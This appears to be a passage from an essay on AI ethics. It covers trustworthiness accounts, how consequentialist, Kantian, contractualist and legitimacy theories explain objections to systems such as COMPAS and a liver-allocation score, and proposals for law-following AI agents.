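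A system can get a function from its designers' intentions or from the history of its kind. Knives, for example, have the historical function of cutting because their cutting has benefited people, which helps explain why knives still exist. The two functions usually coincide, but they can conflict. Suppose a company designs cancer-diagnosis software to crash whenever it encounters a common type of tumour. The software works as its designers intended, but it fails at the function of its kind, because diagnostic software exists because it finds tumours. On this account, the historical function takes priority, so the software is untrustworthy.

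This also explains why different systems need different features. People who are refused a loan need to know why so they can improve their chances next time, so there may be an obligation to make credit-scoring software explainable. A patient might learn little from an explanation of how complicated diagnostic software works, and could trust the software without one.

The account has more difficulty with a system whose function is bad. The makers of a Uyghur alarm intended it to pick out Uyghurs, and police forces will keep buying alarms that do. Whether the alarm also has a historical function depends on who has to benefit from it. If a benefit to the police is enough, an alarm that never fails is trustworthy in the same way that a thumbscrew that never jams is a good thumbscrew. If Uyghurs' interests count too, the alarm may have no historical function, but the account then needs a moral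 theory about whose interests count. It can't add justice as a further obligation, because it requires a system to be just only if that is part of functioning properly, and the alarm's function is unjust.

A defender could fairly reply that the account explains what trustworthiness is, not what anyone should build. But then a system can be trustworthy and still be open to objection because of its purpose. Hart made a similar point about judges. A Nazi judge who wanted to terrorise the public, while leaving a prisoner's family just enough hope to keep them obedient, could intelligently choose a sentence that served this purpose, but the sentence would still be evil.

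Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, add a moral condition. They argue that a system that helps decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or burden is trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both. The Uyghur alarm fails this condition because someone's ethnicity is no reason to suspect them of a crime. But the condition can't settle the dispute over the liver score, because people disagree about which facts are morally important, such as a patient's age.

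Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that the search for morally trustworthy AI is a mistake. They define trusting someone morally as expecting that person to do the right thing for the right reasons, and current AI cannot act for such reasons. They also argue that people who use AI to help them make decisions don't need it to. Someone might let a partner who has never cut hair give them a haircut, trusting the partner to be careful. Moral trust is useful here because the partner has no record at the task. Engineers can test software before anyone uses it, so users can rely on the test results instead.

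Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives phone calls alleging child mistreatment a score of up to 20. Above a certain score, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a human screener decides, and needs to know when to follow the score. For that, it helps to know how reliable the score is, which details of the case produced it, and how it would change if, say, a parent had no recent drug charge. Experiments with other systems have found that information about reliability helps people judge when to rely on the software. Even if the software could feel fear, knowing that fear had produced a score of 15 wouldn't help the screener much.

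One measure that Dorsch and Deroy suggest is the F1 score, which can be written as

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of cases the software correctly flags, *FP* the number it wrongly flags and *FN* the number it misses. If a tool flags 100 families, is right about 60 of them and misses another 20, its F1 score is 120/180, or 0.67. This describes its overall performance and not its confidence about a particular call. The formula also counts a family wrongly flagged and an endangered child missed as equally serious errors, which is a moral judgement that an engineer might make without noticing.

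Reliability is therefore enough for the limited purpose of helping a person decide how far to rely on software that engineers have tested against known answers. In this example, the tool is tested on how well it predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in the long term, but the screener wants to know whether a child is in danger. Parents fighting over custody can also raise the score by repeatedly reporting each other.

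Dorsch and Deroy don't claim that reliability can justify using such a tool in the first place. They describe competence as "completely orthogonal to morality" and point out that someone can be a perfectly competent liar. A companion app that always persuaded a lonely person not to leave would be competent in a similar way.

### How moral theories explain the objections

Munzer explains in *Persons and Consequences* that philosophers commonly divide ethical theories into two main types. Teleological theories judge actions by whether they advance some good end, and deontological theories hold that other things can make an action wrong. Most consequentialist theories are teleological, while Kantian, rights-based and contractualist theories are usually deontological. Theories of legitimacy cover the narrower question of who may hold power.

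| Theory | What makes a system wrong | Objection it explains best | Objection it strains to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | The overall results are worse than those of an alternative | Balance | Means |
| Kantian and rights-based views | It uses people or violates their rights | Means | Balance |
| Contractualism | Someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it | Balance, when a few people lose a lot | Balance, when many people each lose a little |
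| Legitimacy | Someone without the right to do so exercises power | Balance, when the wrong people strike it | Purpose |

Consequentialists treat every objection as a complaint about bad overall results. This explains how engineers can do harm by improving a system for persecuting people, and comparing arrests with scanned faces in London is consequentialist too. The objection to the Zurich experiment is harder to explain this way. If nobody had ever discovered the researchers' lies, and their findings had helped to stop a propaganda campaign, someone who judged the experiment only by its results might have to approve of it.

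A sophisticated consequentialist can reply that researchers are bad judges of when a lie is worthwhile, so everyone will be better off if they follow a strict rule against deception. This reply is good and probably gives the right answer in most real cases, but it makes whether a lie is wrong depend on the general effects of lying. A woman who told the invented rape survivor about her own abuse has a legitimate complaint about what the researchers did to her, whether or not the lie makes anyone else less trusting.

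Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never treat others merely as means explains her complaint better. The researchers needed forum members for their experiment and gave them no chance to refuse. People who believe in moral rights can reach the same conclusion by saying that she had a right not to be experimented on without her knowledge.

The same principle is less useful for the London cameras. The police search for a suspect would go just as well if an innocent passer-by had stayed at home, so although the search burdens her, it is hard to say that the police use her. She may still have a right to privacy, but a woman hiding from a stalker has a right to safety, and a theory that includes both rights must include a way to decide which is stronger. The liver score presents a similar difficulty. Every patient has a claim to the liver, and respect for persons doesn't settle whether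 the health service should count five years or twenty.

Contractualists ask what principles people could justify to each other. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. This means comparing individual complaints without adding them together, which explains why a small convenience for a million people can't justify ruining one person's life. A 30-year-old patient can object to a five-year limit because it ignores most of the life she could gain. A 65-year-old can object to a twenty-year limit because he may die this year so that she can live longer later. Contractualism doesn't guarantee an answer, but it directs attention to the people with the strongest objections.

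British judges used similar reasoning when they refused to multiply a camera's effect on one passer-by by the number of people who passed it. Both lines of reasoning have a similar drawback: if each person loses very little, nobody has a strong complaint, even when everyone together loses the chance to protest without the police watching. Contractualists can allow groups to object as well, but then they have to explain how a group's complaint differs from the sum of its members' complaints.

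### Who may exercise the power

Some people object to a system even when they approve of its goal and can't fault its decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a careful investor who would manage an impulsive friend's money much better than the friend does, but is not entitled to manage it. They think people who defend an automated system as fair, accurate or efficient often overlook this kind of complaint.

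Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks separately what people use power for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. He calls the right to use power "proper authority" and reserves "legitimacy" for the rules about how to use it, whereas Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the question of who has that right. Lazar thinks any one-way power over other people is in tension with their freedom, their equality, and their ability to govern themselves together. A good enough goal can override these concerns but does not remove them. For example, Stone and Mittelstadt think South Africa's apartheid government could justifiably enforce the law against murder, though this did not give it the right to rule.

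Software can give someone this kind of power without anyone deciding they should have it. The American company Northpointe sold courts a program called COMPAS, which estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. According to Lazar, Northpointe's chief executive could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done this without going through legislatures or courts.

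Stone and Mittelstadt don't demand fresh permission for every use of software. An employer who already has the right to choose staff may not need it, but a new arrangement does if it changes who decides or what they are able to do. They consider three ways to justify new power:

- Consent. People have to understand what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Poor people often have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they haven't freely accepted.
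- Public reason. This is the philosopher John Rawls's idea that political power needs a basis that no reasonable person would reject. It works best for basic rights. It is less likely to settle how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime.
- Democratic authorisation. People share control of the decision, with equal influence over it. Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about this option, but they don't claim that it makes the results fair.

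On this approach, even if five years were the best limit for the liver score, patients could still object that nobody had authorised statisticians to choose it for them.

Lazar also explains why an authorised power must be open to checking. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to appoint 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish can't prove that the order has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. On his view, officials owe explanations mainly to the whole community that authorises them. Telling one patient her score doesn't meet this duty if voters never learn about the calculator's five-year limit.

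Authorisation alone is not enough, because people can authorise terrible things. A free and fair vote to mulch the elderly would not make mulching them right. Lazar avoids this problem by also requiring a good purpose. Another objection is that good results can matter more than who decides. A patient near death might prefer an accurate score from experts whom nobody chose to a less accurate one that won a public vote. Lazar denies that competence alone gives someone the right to rule, and the example of the friend's money supports him. But that example differs from ranking patients, because the friend can manage the money alone, even if badly, while somebody has to rank the patients.

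### Law as a public stand-in for morality

If philosophers can't agree on what makes a system wrong, it may be better to use the law as a practical substitute for morality. In *Is Lawful AI Ethical AI?* (2022), Kortz, Fjeld and colleagues argue that engineers have a better chance of building AI that obeys the law than AI that behaves morally. Moral standards differ between people and places, while laws are usually explicit, written down and at least roughly compatible with local moral norms.

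Some theorists call the law an imperfect substitute for ethics, partly because there are many steps between a moral principle and what a machine does. For example, people may agree that employers should treat applicants fairly. Legislators turn this into a ban on discrimination on certain grounds, and engineers turn the ban into a test that compares selection rates. Hiring software can pass the test and still reject people for unfair reasons.

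The case for using the law is particularly strong for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and want companies to design them to obey human laws. Kolt and colleagues add that the law is much more detailed than the principles AI companies write for their models. Courts have tested it in real disputes, and it contains methods for interpreting unclear rules and changing old ones. An agent that trades shares may get little guidance from an instruction to be fair, but it can follow the rules on insider trading.

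These arguments are strongest when someone wants to impose a standard on other people, for the same reason that it matters whether voters or a company decides how an army uses AI. They are weaker when a company decides what to build. The company can practise soft ethics by holding itself to a stricter standard than the law requires, and people who disagree with that standard can usually buy from someone else.

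Unjust laws are the hardest problem for anyone who uses the law as a substitute for morality. Kolt and colleagues say that AI systems clearly should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. This exception is hard to reconcile with their claim that following legal rules is "necessary, but not sufficient", because a machine that refused to help with a lawful genocide would break the law but do the right thing. They could answer that they mean only laws made by legitimate institutions, but democracies have passed racist laws too.

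They are less certain about ordinary injustice, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it. If software could choose which taxes to collect, people would no longer be equal before the law, and the software's makers would have a power nobody had voted to give them. But software that enforced every law without exception would remove the chance that an official might refuse to enforce an unjust one. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could follow international human rights where national law violates them. This would at least be a public standard rather than one company's opinion, but it might offer little guidance on the tax.

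The suggestion would work better against an alarm that detects Uyghurs, because such an alarm discriminates openly. A company could train its model to refuse to sort faces by ethnicity, whatever the local law required. The police could still order the alarm from a company whose model did not refuse.
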